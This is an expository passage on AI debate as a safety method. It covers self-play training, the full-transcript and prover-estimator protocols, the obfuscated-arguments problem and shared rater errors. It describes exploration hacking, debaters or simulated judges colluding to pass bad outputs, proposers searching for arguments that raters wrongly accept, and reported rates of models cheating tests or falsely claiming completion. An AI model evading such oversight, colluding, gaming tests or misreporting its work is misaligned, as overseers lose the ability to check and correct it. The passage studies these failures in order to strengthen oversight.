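Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the models will learn to predict people better through self-play, that is, by playing the debate game against each other. They point to AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go this way. No human player could have told it which moves to make, but the only feedback it needed was who had won each finished game, which anyone can check.

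Each problem is a separate zero-sum game between the two models. In one round of training on a contract, for example, the proposer could write a draft and a transcript, the challenger could name a step, and a rater could judge it. If the step is wrong, training makes the challenger more likely to raise such objections and the proposer less likely to write such steps. If the step is correct, training does the reverse. Both models start with a good deal of knowledge about human judgement from earlier training on text, and each verdict adds to it.

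Each debate produces a verdict on only one step, so even ten thousand debates are too few to measure the accuracy that a long transcript requires. If a model predicted all ten thousand verdicts correctly, and the steps were a random sample, one could be 95% confident only that its error rate was below 0.03%, which still allows up to 30 false alarms in 100,000 steps. Disputed steps aren't a random sample, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on the steps that neither model questions.

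Early in training, the challenger may get no useful feedback. If it names steps at random and one in 100,000 is false, it wins about once in 100,000 debates. Training would have to begin with short arguments, or with a challenger that already finds errors much better than chance, and then move on to longer arguments.

Another problem arises when people use the trained models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rule is to trust the proposer's output unless the challenger objects, without asking a human. But in the deterministic protocol, the challenger always names a step. If the transcript is correct, the challenger loses whichever step it names, so training gives it no reason to hold back a baseless objection. A rater dismisses such objections during training, but nobody does so once the models are in use, and the user would have to throw away every contract.

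The game therefore needs a reward for silence. For example, the challenger could get 0.1 for staying silent, 1 for a successful objection and 0 for a failed one, with the proposer getting the rest of the point so that the game remains zero-sum. The challenger then does best to object only when it expects to win more than 10% of the time. But a challenger with 101 equally good objections expects to win only about 1% of the time, so it would stay silent about a bad contract, and the user would trust the contract. Silence is good evidence that a contract is sound only if the challenger usually finds flaws when they exist.

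### A winning strategy that training may not find

The theorem guarantees that an honest winning strategy exists, but not that training will find it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in detail. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The one in this paper concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. It relies on a different debate protocol, but the argument about training also applies to the full-transcript protocol.

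The first main claim of the sketch is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, which means that neither model could do much better by switching to any other policy. A policy here covers a model's behaviour in all debates and not just its moves in one of them. Buhl and colleagues split this claim into three parts:

- **An efficient pair of models in such an equilibrium exists.** A proof can establish this. For the full-transcript protocol, Theorem 5.3 provides it, as long as both models predict people perfectly.
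- **Training has reached a local equilibrium**, where small changes no longer help either model. Developers can see that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look roughly reasonable.
- **The local equilibrium is also approximately global.** For this, Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence.

Training may not teach the challenger to find every kind of error. For example, a challenger might find simple arithmetic errors but never a misused definition, and the proposer might learn to put all its errors into definitions. If no small change to the challenger's policy helps it find these errors, training stops improving it and the win rates look stable. A developer who sees only the win rates can't tell whether the proposer has become honest or the challenger is missing its errors.

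Buhl and colleagues support the third part with the fact that a computer can quickly find equilibria in some related games that are small enough to write out as a table. The debate game is far too large for that. They acknowledge that they have no good evidence that training won't get stuck, but they guess that the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy during training so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a challenger could avoid a certain kind of objection to keep people from learning about it.

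They call for evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards in this way, and say that nobody yet knows how to get it reliably. One of their ideas is to freeze the proposer and keep training the challenger against it. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking by the proposer. The same experiment could show that the challenger was missing flaws before, if extra training lets it defeat the frozen proposer more often. If it doesn't, there may be no flaws left, or only flaws that this challenger can't learn to find.

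Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can make their argument strong. Even a successful version would only limit the share of wrong outputs, so they restrict it to settings where a few errors can't do serious harm. It suits research assistance better than contract drafting, where a single comma can cost millions.

### A stronger proposer, or a friendly one

In the theorem, a more capable proposer has no advantage because the oracle gives the challenger the answers people would give. If the challenger has to predict those answers instead, a more capable proposer can look for steps that the challenger will misjudge.

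Pandit and colleagues' results suggest this is a real danger. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of their three solvers, could not identify the errors in the other two models' solutions, while all three models caught its errors most easily. The proofs in Wang and colleagues' test came from GPT-4o, a much older model than those checking them, so their figures may overstate how well a challenger would do against an equally strong proposer.

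Pandit and colleagues are more hopeful. They had each of the three models grade its own solutions and found that, on nearly all problems, it graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. They conclude from this that a checker may not have to be as powerful as the model it checks. But this is a low bar, because if 60% of the steps in a solution are right, a model that approves every step also grades 60% of them correctly, without finding a single error. The scores for locating the first error are a better guide, and they don't show that checking is easy.

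Training both debaters from the same model would make them about equally capable, but would also make it easier for them to cooperate. The zero-sum game discourages cooperation during training, because a challenger that doesn't point out the proposer's mistakes gives up reward. This incentive disappears when people use the models without judging the debates. If both copies preferred a bad contract to pass, they could then let it, and the user would see only that the challenger had no objections.

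Buhl and colleagues want training to continue during use partly for this reason. In their sketch, debates evaluate all of the agent's answers and actions, and developers regularly retrain the models on the results. That requires far more verdicts than people can give, so a model that simulates human judgement decides the debates. This simulated judge could also collude with the models it is judging, by misrepresenting what people think to help them. They would test whether it can deceive in this way, but they doubt that testing will be enough for very capable judges.

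A user could also mix transcripts containing known false steps with the real ones. If the challenger doesn't object to the false steps, it is either too weak to find them or unwilling to object, so its failure to object to other transcripts is weak evidence that they are correct. Datasets such as *FindTheFlaws* could supply realistic errors. The test would fail if the challenger could tell the planted errors from real ones.

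### Experiments with debating models

Experiments on debate itself have mostly tested whether it helps a judge choose the right answer. In many of them, the judge answers questions about a short story that only the debaters can read, and the debaters support their answers with quotes. Recchia and colleagues summarise the main results up to 2024. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, who might argue for either answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) trained models only to be persuasive, without telling them the right answers, and found that their debates helped both human and model judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024) added mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, and found that debate generally beat a single adviser on those tasks too.

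Beating a single adviser isn't a very demanding standard, because a judge who listens to a dishonest adviser may do worse than one who gets no help. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate had improved accuracy when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but not when the judge had most or all of it. Someone reviewing a long contract is between these two cases, because they have the whole text but not the time to read it.

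The evidence on training is also encouraging but limited. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained language models to win debates through self-play, and this made judges more accurate. Training on wins alone can therefore improve verdicts, at least in short debates, but this doesn't show that self-play teaches a model to find one false step among 100,000. Buhl and colleagues point out that most of the earlier experiments used the same set of story questions and simple protocols, in which debaters rarely split an argument into smaller and smaller parts. They also list whether training reliably reaches an equilibrium as an open question.

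These experiments don't test the full-transcript protocol. Their debaters exchange arguments, and the judge weighs the whole discussion instead of a single disputed step. As Recchia and colleagues observe, most studies record only whether the judge reached the right verdict. If a judge rejects a false answer because of a mistaken objection, this will still count as a success.

There is better evidence that models can help people find flaws. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries of texts when they could also read a model's criticisms. However, those people had the whole summary and could look for further flaws themselves.

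A direct test of the full-transcript protocol would use a procedure M and long transcripts in which the experimenters know every false step. The challenger would name one location per transcript, and raters would see only that step. The most informative result would be how quickly the challenger's success rate falls as the transcripts grow from ten steps to a thousand or more. The tests of error finding come closest, but they cover only the challenger's part, and most use solutions short enough for a person to read.

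## Arguments too large to write out in full

The full-transcript protocol works only if the proposer can write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues named this as a key limitation. A model may be able to solve a problem without being able to write out such an argument.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how much longer an argument can get when it is written in steps a person can judge. In training, a model may learn shortcuts that let it answer in a few steps, none of which a person could judge. If human judgement is a computation, and any computation can simulate another with only a polynomial slowdown, the same answer in human-sized steps should be at most polynomially longer. But if the model takes a million steps and the human version takes the square of that, the transcript has a trillion steps. The human version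 might even be as long as all the text the model learned from.

### Expanding only the disputed branch

Recursive debate is meant to avoid writing all this out. The proposer first gives the argument in large steps that only a model can judge. The challenger disputes one step, and the proposer breaks only that step into smaller ones. They repeat this until the disputed step is small enough for a person to judge.

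Suppose an argument has 1,000 large steps, each of which expands into 1,000 small ones. The full transcript has a million entries, but the debate needs only 2,000, made up of the 1,000 large steps and the 1,000 small steps from one of them. If each small step expands into 1,000 more, the debate needs 3,000 entries instead of a billion.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. The proposer writes a pull request (a proposed change to a program's code), and the challenger reviews it. The challenger claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer defends the function by tracing what it does with that input, step by step. The challenger then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library function. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the challenger replies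 that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. A person can now settle the debate by looking up a version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

In the full-transcript protocol, the proposer would have to document in advance how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection. If the pull request called 500 library functions, the proposer would have to establish the version and behaviour of all 500, even though the challenger would dispute only one.

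### Knowing that there is a flaw but not where

The challenger in a recursive debate has to know which branch contains the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Researchers found the problem of obfuscated arguments in experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge. The experiments continued the research in which Barnes and colleagues had introduced cross-examination. The debates were about physics problems, such as icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. To get judges who could reason well but needed help with the physics, the researchers accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. They changed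 the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from evading questions or exploiting ambiguous words, but they found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying. Each argument was a tree of claims and subclaims, and finding the flaw seemed to require looking at every claim. The honest arguments were also long. Two honest trees had around 30 claims each, even with less than half of each tree written out. In these trees, the two debaters' probabilities for the final subclaims differed by at most four percentage points (about 100% against 96%). To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a subclaim, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

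This evidence comes from experience, and the researchers report no success rates. When a reader asked whether they had checked if other experts could find the flaw in the arguments, they said they hadn't done so systematically. The experiments therefore show that skilled people can build such arguments, but not how often a trained model would.

**How to build one.** Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. Barnes and Christiano suggest picking a statement A that neither debater knows to be true or false, and making two claims:

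1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The opponent may know that F is false, perhaps from a direct calculation, but not which claim to attack. The dishonest debater then defends each claim in the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds, the argument rests on 1,024 subclaims, of which exactly one is false. If each chosen statement was equally likely to be true or false, each subclaim has a 99.9% chance of being true. A judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find it correct.

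Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes, and nobody has published those primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime because, apart from 1 and itself, it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false. But a debater that could always tell which one to attack could find a factor by repeating this with different values of X, and no known method can find one in a feasible amount of time.

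A judge can't simply reject every argument whose flaw nobody can point to, because a dishonest debater can also say about a correct argument that there must be a mistake in it somewhere. In the honest case, every step the judge checks is correct, while in the dishonest case almost every one is. (Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat a debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that a proof about the quick test is much easier to check than a claim about factors. They saw no such difference in the physics arguments.)

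### Why a full transcript avoids the problem

A proposer claiming that RSA-2048 has no factors would need a full transcript to list the result of dividing it by every candidate up to its square root. That is about 10³⁰⁸ entries, too many to write out. If a false argument is short enough to write out, the transcript contains the false step in a form that a person could judge, and a challenger that predicts people well can find it by checking every entry.

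In a comment on the 2020 post, a reader proposed much the same solution, in which each debater writes a complete argument and quotes from the other's. The reader was told in reply that this works and is close to how one would actually run a debate. But this approach limits debate to questions whose full argument the debaters have time to write. Barnes and Christiano conclude that polynomial-time debaters can then establish only claims in the complexity class MA, which is about what the 2023 theorems achieve.

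Barnes and Christiano consider this a serious limitation. They think there are many more questions on which experts are justified in being 90% confident than questions for which they could write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

One attempt to fix recursive debate was to let the challenger test whether the proposer can solve the kind of problem its argument depends on. In the RSA case, the challenger could multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask a separate copy of the proposer whether the product has factors in various ranges. Because the challenger already has the factors, it can expose a proposer that only pretends to be able to find them. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this doesn't work in general, because for some problems, producing an example with a known solution is as hard as solving a given one. The copy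 could also answer honestly that it doesn't know, and the debate would then need a way to establish that the test problem was as hard as the original. The paper's authors didn't know how to formalise that requirement.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues instead relieve the challenger of having to find the flaw. They call the proposer Alice, or the prover, and the other model Bob, or the estimator. Bob only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that an estimate is wrong. The debate goes as follows:

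1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability agrees with Alice's answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. If these new probabilities imply a different value for the current claim than Bob gave before, Alice gains points for having predicted the right direction and loses points for the wrong one.
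5. Alice picks a subclaim where Bob's probability is allegedly wrong, and they repeat steps 2 to 5 with it.
6. In the last round, a person judges the chosen subclaim, and Alice gains or loses points in proportion to Bob's error, again depending on the direction.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, and points are worth more in each round than in the one before.

For example, Alice might claim that caffeine improves learning and support this with eight trials. Suppose the conclusion holds unless at least four of the trials are flawed, and all eight are sound. There is only one split, and the initial agreement is worth 1/4, the consistency check 1/2, and the human judgement 1.

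If Bob honestly gives a probability of 100%, Alice gets only 0.25. If he says 40%, her expected reward for the initial agreement falls to 0.10. If Bob then gives each trial its true probability of 100%, he contradicts the 40%, and Alice gains half of the 60-point difference, or 0.30. To stay consistent, Bob could claim a 60% chance that some four of the eight trials are flawed, which gives each trial a 70% probability of being sound. A person then checks the trial Alice picks and finds it sound, and Alice gains the 30-point difference, again 0.30. Either way, Alice gets 0.40 instead of 0.25, so Bob loses 0.15 by lying.

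| Alice's expected points | Bob is honest | Bob says 40%, then 100% for each trial | Bob says 40%, then 70% for each trial | A proof with eight steps: Bob says 40%, then 92.5% for each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agreement | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Consistency check | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Human judgement | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.175 |

In the last column, Alice supports a true claim with a proof that fails if any of its eight steps is wrong. Bob can now justify the 40% by claiming a 60% chance that exactly one step is wrong, which lowers the probability of each step by only 7.5 points. Even after a person confirms the step Alice picks, she ends up with less than she would against an honest Bob. Bob therefore does better by lying, so an honest Alice can't rely on this argument.

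### Stable and unstable arguments

The stability condition separates these two cases. A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims can change the probability of the main claim by at most ρ times ε. It resembles the Lipschitz condition, but applies to a single split. The calculations here follow from this definition:

| | Eight trials, at least four must fail | Eight steps, one failure is enough |
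|---|---|---|
| ρ | 2 | 8 |
| Largest change in the main claim if each subclaim is off by 5 points | 10 points | 40 points |
| The same if each is off by 12.5 points | 25 points | 100 points |
| Growth of an error over four levels of splitting | up to 16-fold | up to 4,096-fold |

In general, if there are q true subclaims and the conclusion fails only when at least m of them fail, ρ is q/m. Adding evidence therefore helps only if a larger share of the total would have to fail. With sixteen trials of which eight would have to fail, ρ is still 2.

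The growth over several levels determines how many debates training needs. In an ordinary recursive debate, a challenger that picks branches at random needs about qᵈ debates to catch a single flaw, where d is the number of levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol needs only about ρᵈ debates to give a useful training signal. With eight trials at each of four levels and ρ = 2, that is about 16 debates instead of 4,096. For proofs in which every step must hold, ρ equals q, so the protocol saves no debates.

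### What the theorem guarantees

Like the full-transcript protocol, prover-estimator debate has completeness and soundness guarantees, but they apply to Alice's average score, not to the verdict in a single debate.

- **Completeness:** If Alice knows the right answer to the question and to every subclaim, and the splits are ρ-stable, then an honest Alice can expect a score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does and however much computing power Bob has.
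- **Soundness:** For any strategy Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps Alice's average score below the share of questions Alice answers correctly, times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error.

In the caffeine example, where ρ is 2 and there is one split, an honest Alice is guaranteed 1/4 of a point. An Alice that answers 80% of questions correctly averages at most 0.2, plus the small error. Training can therefore reward accuracy. But a client deciding whether to sign a particular contract doesn't get a verdict with a known reliability, which the full-transcript protocol would provide.

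Soundness doesn't require stability, and it holds against obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with eight subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. Bob gives each subclaim an 87.5% probability of being true. If Alice picks one and says this probability is too low, Alice gains 12.5 points seven times out of eight, when the subclaim is true, and loses 87.5 points one time in eight, when it is false, for an average gain of zero.

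For this to work, Bob must be able to say that the subclaims can't all be true. If the subclaims were independent and Bob gave each of the eight a probability of 87.5%, the false claim would have a 34% chance of being true. The protocol therefore lets Bob's probability for each subclaim depend on the answers to the earlier ones. If the first seven are true, for instance, Bob can give the eighth a probability of zero.

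In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare obfuscation to a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are. In a recursive debate, Bob would have to find one. In a prover-estimator debate, he can give low probabilities to the claims that the code works, and Alice can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. To get the code accepted, the programmer has to supply enough good tests that the code probably works even if Bob doubts any single test. This is a reasonable demand, and some human reviewers make it too.

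However, the protocol also rejects true claims if Alice knows only unstable arguments for them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because their protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. Alice needs only one stable argument for a claim, and training should favour it over unstable ones.

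That still leaves arguments that are stable except in one place. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), points out that most computations have at least one such place. For example, Alice may have to settle what the question means before presenting any evidence, and a mistake there can ruin the rest of the argument. The 2025 theorems assume that everyone knows these parts of the argument, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. Another open problem is how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. If all eight caffeine trials used the same faulty exam, that single mistake would overturn the conclusion.

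### How much Bob has to compute

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's. That is true in the sense of complexity theory if the number of subclaims, q, stays fixed as problems grow, but the constant can be huge. Bob needs a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and the bound in their proof is proportional to q times 2³ᵠ. For eight subclaims, that factor is about 134 million, and each further subclaim multiplies it by roughly eight. This is only an upper bound, so a trained model might need far less effort, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

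The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find Bob's strategy. It constructs the strategy by starting with uniform probabilities and adjusting them whenever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. This takes few enough adjustments to limit the strategy's size. But each adjustment compares Bob's probabilities with the right answers, which take exponential computing power to obtain, so nobody can run the procedure in practice. UK AISI suspects that this kind of proof requires an exponential-time procedure, but lists the question as open. Training would have to find a good Bob in some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that Alice always learns against an opponent that has adapted to its current strategy.

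### The correction of July 2026

The main theorem of the original preprint contained an error. In their revision of 23 July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace it to the definition of stability and credit the last three authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, with finding and fixing it. The original definition limited changes in each subclaim's conditional probability, given the answers to earlier subclaims. The corrected definition, which the tables above use, limits changes in each subclaim's marginal probability, or overall chance of being true.

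The difference matters because Bob can claim that subclaims fail together. Suppose he says there is a 20% chance that some four of the eight caffeine trials are flawed. Each trial then has a 90% marginal probability of being sound, only 10 points from the truth, but the main claim is off by 20 points. The conditional probabilities are much further from the truth. If the first three trials Bob considers are flawed, he must give the others a much higher chance of being flawed. The original condition applied only when all the conditional errors were small, so it didn't cover this strategy. If every conditional error is at most 10 points, the chance that four or more trials fail is only about 0.5%.

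The original condition therefore made arguments look much more stable. It required ρ to be below 1, so that errors would shrink from the subclaims to the main claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post gives the example of an argument in which 90% confidence in each subclaim justifies 95% confidence in the main claim. Under the corrected definition, ρ can't be below 1 for any argument that could fail, because Bob can always claim a 10% chance that all the subclaims are false at once, which lowers confidence in the main claim to 90% as well. Errors can now grow at every level, and to account for this, the revised rewards make each round worth ρ times as much as the last.

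The revision keeps the protocol's basic design but makes deep arguments require more computation. With ρ = 2, an honest Alice's guaranteed score after ten levels is 1/2¹¹, or about 0.0005, and the error allowed in the soundness guarantee must be even smaller. Bob's size bound grows with the inverse square of that error.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who had described the obfuscated arguments problem with Christiano, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post in June 2025. The technical work impressed her, but she didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading. (The title is the same in the 2026 revision, but its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.)

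In reply to Jacob Pfau, Barnes said that prover-estimator debate didn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. She had always thought the hard part was completeness, which means accepting honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones, rather than rejecting everything that might be obfuscated. She has a point, because the honest physics arguments were long and an error in any of many places could undermine them, so the protocol would probably reject them along with the dishonest ones. Still, a protocol that keeps a dishonest proposer from benefiting is useful for training even if it rejects some correct answers.

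Barnes saw two ways in which debate might still succeed. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because her method of constructing them doesn't work for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. She thought the debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might be able to detect when the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. Mathematicians can quickly see whether a proposed lemma about primality testing is right, but they can't see which range contains a factor of RSA-2048. A protocol that could use this difference could accept some long and unstable arguments.

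Irving agreed with her first comment. He said that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets that test for obfuscation. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with the debates, and experiments that test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, since many studies test only whether it beats some baseline. Pfau suggested a debate about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it's unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

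Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both have the same abilities, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a much stronger model, he expects there to be arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### Answers without a checkable argument

Prover-estimator debate doesn't require the models to write out the argument, but its theorem still assumes that one exists. Every question must have a proof of the right answer, whether yes or no, that someone could check in polynomial time by asking people about single steps.

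Some of what a model has learned may have no such proof. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from reasoning step by step from knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data. Someone who has solved many physics problems may correctly sense that one approach will get messy and another won't, without being able to justify this to a judge. In 2025 Barnes gave the example of unsupervised translation, which she credits to Christiano. A model might learn two languages from separate texts, with no translated examples, and then translate a sentence correctly. The only justification might be that this translation fits best with all the text it was trained on.

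One could write out the model's calculation, and a person could check each multiplication in it. This would establish what the model's answer is, but not that it is right. The reasons for trusting the answer are in the model's training data, and an argument covering all of that data may be far too long to write out, or may not exist in a form that people can judge.

In the full-transcript protocol, M rejects every witness for such an answer, so an honest challenger wins and the judge rejects the translation even if it is correct. Someone could write an M that accepts a track record instead. For example, M could have bilingual people check 200 of the model's other translations and accept the new one if at least 190 are right. People can check this short argument, and it may be good enough for everyday translation. But it is weak evidence about the sentence in question if a dishonest model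 can choose which sentences to mistranslate.

The prover-estimator theorem gives no guarantee for such answers either. UK AISI warns that if no perfect answer exists, "the debate could output anything". Alice could still split a claim about a translation into subclaims, but if the judge speaks only one of the languages, the final judgement would be a guess, and training would reward translations that sound right. UK AISI therefore asks whether one could prove a weaker property, honesty, meaning that the debate returns the model's best guess even when nobody can establish that the guess is correct.

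For knowledge of this kind, Barnes and Christiano look beyond debate to methods that would give people reason to trust what a model has learned from data in general. Barnes was a little more hopeful in a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, suggesting that a proposer defending a false translation might find it hard to avoid contradicting itself fairly soon. If she is right, a challenger could ask separate copies of the proposer to translate related sentences and look for inconsistent answers.

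## When human judgement of a step is wrong

If the proposer can write out its whole argument and the challenger finds every step where the transcript differs from what raters would say, the debate reproduces the verdict of M, including any mistakes the raters make. For example, suppose a ten-year supply contract lets the supplier raise its fee by up to 10% a year, and the proposer argues that the fee can at most double. If most raters add up ten increases of 10%, they will agree, although compounding lets the fee grow to about 2.6 times its starting level.

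In the theorems, the correct answer to a step is whatever the oracle answers, so "the fee can at most double" counts as a correct entry. A challenger that does the calculation properly and objects will lose the debate, and training will make it less likely to object next time. M could prevent this mistake by leaving the calculation to a program, but whoever writes M can do this only for mistakes they know people make.

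### Errors that more raters can't fix

Random disagreement about a step averages out if the judge asks enough people, but an error that most people share doesn't. A majority of 25 raters is right about 98% of the time if 70% of raters judge the step correctly, but wrong about 98% of the time if only 30% do. In the second case, asking more people makes a wrong majority more likely. UK AISI warns that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time.

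Experts share errors too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed light travelled through. A debate judged by physicists in 1880 would presumably have accepted arguments that relied on it. Physicists eventually corrected the mistake through experiments, starting with Michelson and Morley's in 1887. A debate can benefit from such correction only if M tells someone to run the experiment.

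None of the debate protocols discussed so far would detect such an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let human judgement settle the final round of prover-estimator debate, and Li and colleagues observe that all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgement as a black box. In practice, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, developers usually train a reward model on a limited number of human ratings and use it in place of the raters. Such a model reproduces the errors people share and introduces new ones.

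Splitting an argument into steps can still help if people judge the steps more reliably than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some steps will remain so difficult that experts disagree about them, such as judging how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to the safety of another. They say it is an open question how often the steps in this kind of research are easier to judge than the whole argument.

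### Searching for errors that people accept

Shared errors become much more dangerous when the proposer can choose which argument to submit. Suppose that one false argument in 10,000 contains only errors that people accept. A proposer that writes a single false argument will almost certainly lose. But if it writes 10,000 and submits the one most likely to pass, it has a 63% chance of having at least one that passes. With 30,000 arguments, that chance rises to 95%.

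The proposer doesn't need raters for this search, because it can predict their answers. The challenger can't stop the proposer, since every step in the chosen argument matches what raters would say. Under Definition 3.1, the result counts as the right answer, because one accepted witness is enough.

Training can have the same effect without any intention to deceive, because each accepted argument makes similar arguments more likely. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect the errors that remain after such training to be mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Some may also be unlike any human mistake. In their example, an AI agent writes a test of whether another model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it.

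The harder sound arguments are to find, the more often an accepted argument is false. Suppose raters accept every sound argument and one in 10,000 false ones. If half of the arguments the proposer considers are sound, about one accepted argument in 10,000 is false. On a very hard problem, perhaps only one argument in 10,000 is sound. Raters would then accept, on average, one sound argument and one false one out of every 10,000, so about half of the accepted arguments would be false.

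Models already seem to cheat more when a task is harder. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have completed its task. Many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch, but debate is meant for work where errors won't be easy to catch.

Better raters make the search more expensive, and so does an M that a single false step can't mislead. If raters' errors on different steps are independent, the proposer has to try this many false arguments on average to find one that passes:

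| Share of false steps that raters accept | One false step is enough | Two are needed | Three are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |

So it helps a lot if M requires several separate reasons for a conclusion. The protocol by Li and colleagues encourages this, because the challenger wins if it shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on single subclaims. In their example, a proposer that lists 66 of 99 papers in support of a false claim needs raters to be wrong about at least 17 of them, but one that lists 50 might need raters to be wrong about only one.

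However, the proposer will look for errors that aren't independent. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that each give evidence that a new model is safe but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong and the raters believe it, they will accept all ten papers. The proposer then needs only one error that the raters accept, even though M asked for ten separate reasons.

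### Would reading the whole argument help?

A person who reads the whole argument may notice an error that a rater misses, but this depends on why the rater misses it. A well-known false proof shows one case where the reader does better:

1. Let a = b, where b is not zero.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factor both sides: (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b).
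5. Divide both sides by a − b: a + b = b.
6. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, so 2 = 1.

A rater who sees only lines 4 and 5 will probably approve the step, because it looks like an ordinary cancellation. Someone who reads all six lines knows that 2 isn't 1, and will keep looking until they realise that a − b is zero. The rater could also realise this if the query included line 1. M therefore has to include every assumption a step relies on, not just the line before it. For a contract clause, this means the definitions it uses and any exceptions to it elsewhere in the text. M could also require a separate entry stating that a − b isn't zero, which a rater could easily reject.

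A debater might also define the same term differently in different subclaims, as with "affiliate" in the contract. Buhl and colleagues think protocols with cross-examination avoid this problem but prover-estimator debate doesn't. They hope later protocols can combine the two.

The reader of the false proof also has the advantage of seeing the conclusion. M could show raters the conclusion along with the disputed step, and anyone who saw "2 = 1" would be suspicious. But this could cause errors when raters have strong opinions about the conclusion. A rater who is sure that caffeine doesn't help students might reject a good step because it supports the conclusion that caffeine does help.

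Another option is to let the challenger explain its objection. In the 2023 protocol it only names a location, so the rater has to find the problem alone. One sentence, such as "a − b is zero here", would probably let most people see the mistake in line 5. However, a dishonest challenger could use its sentence to persuade raters to reject a correct step, so the proposer would need a chance to reply. Raters' answers would then depend on the models' arguments as well as on the step itself, and the proofs don't cover this.

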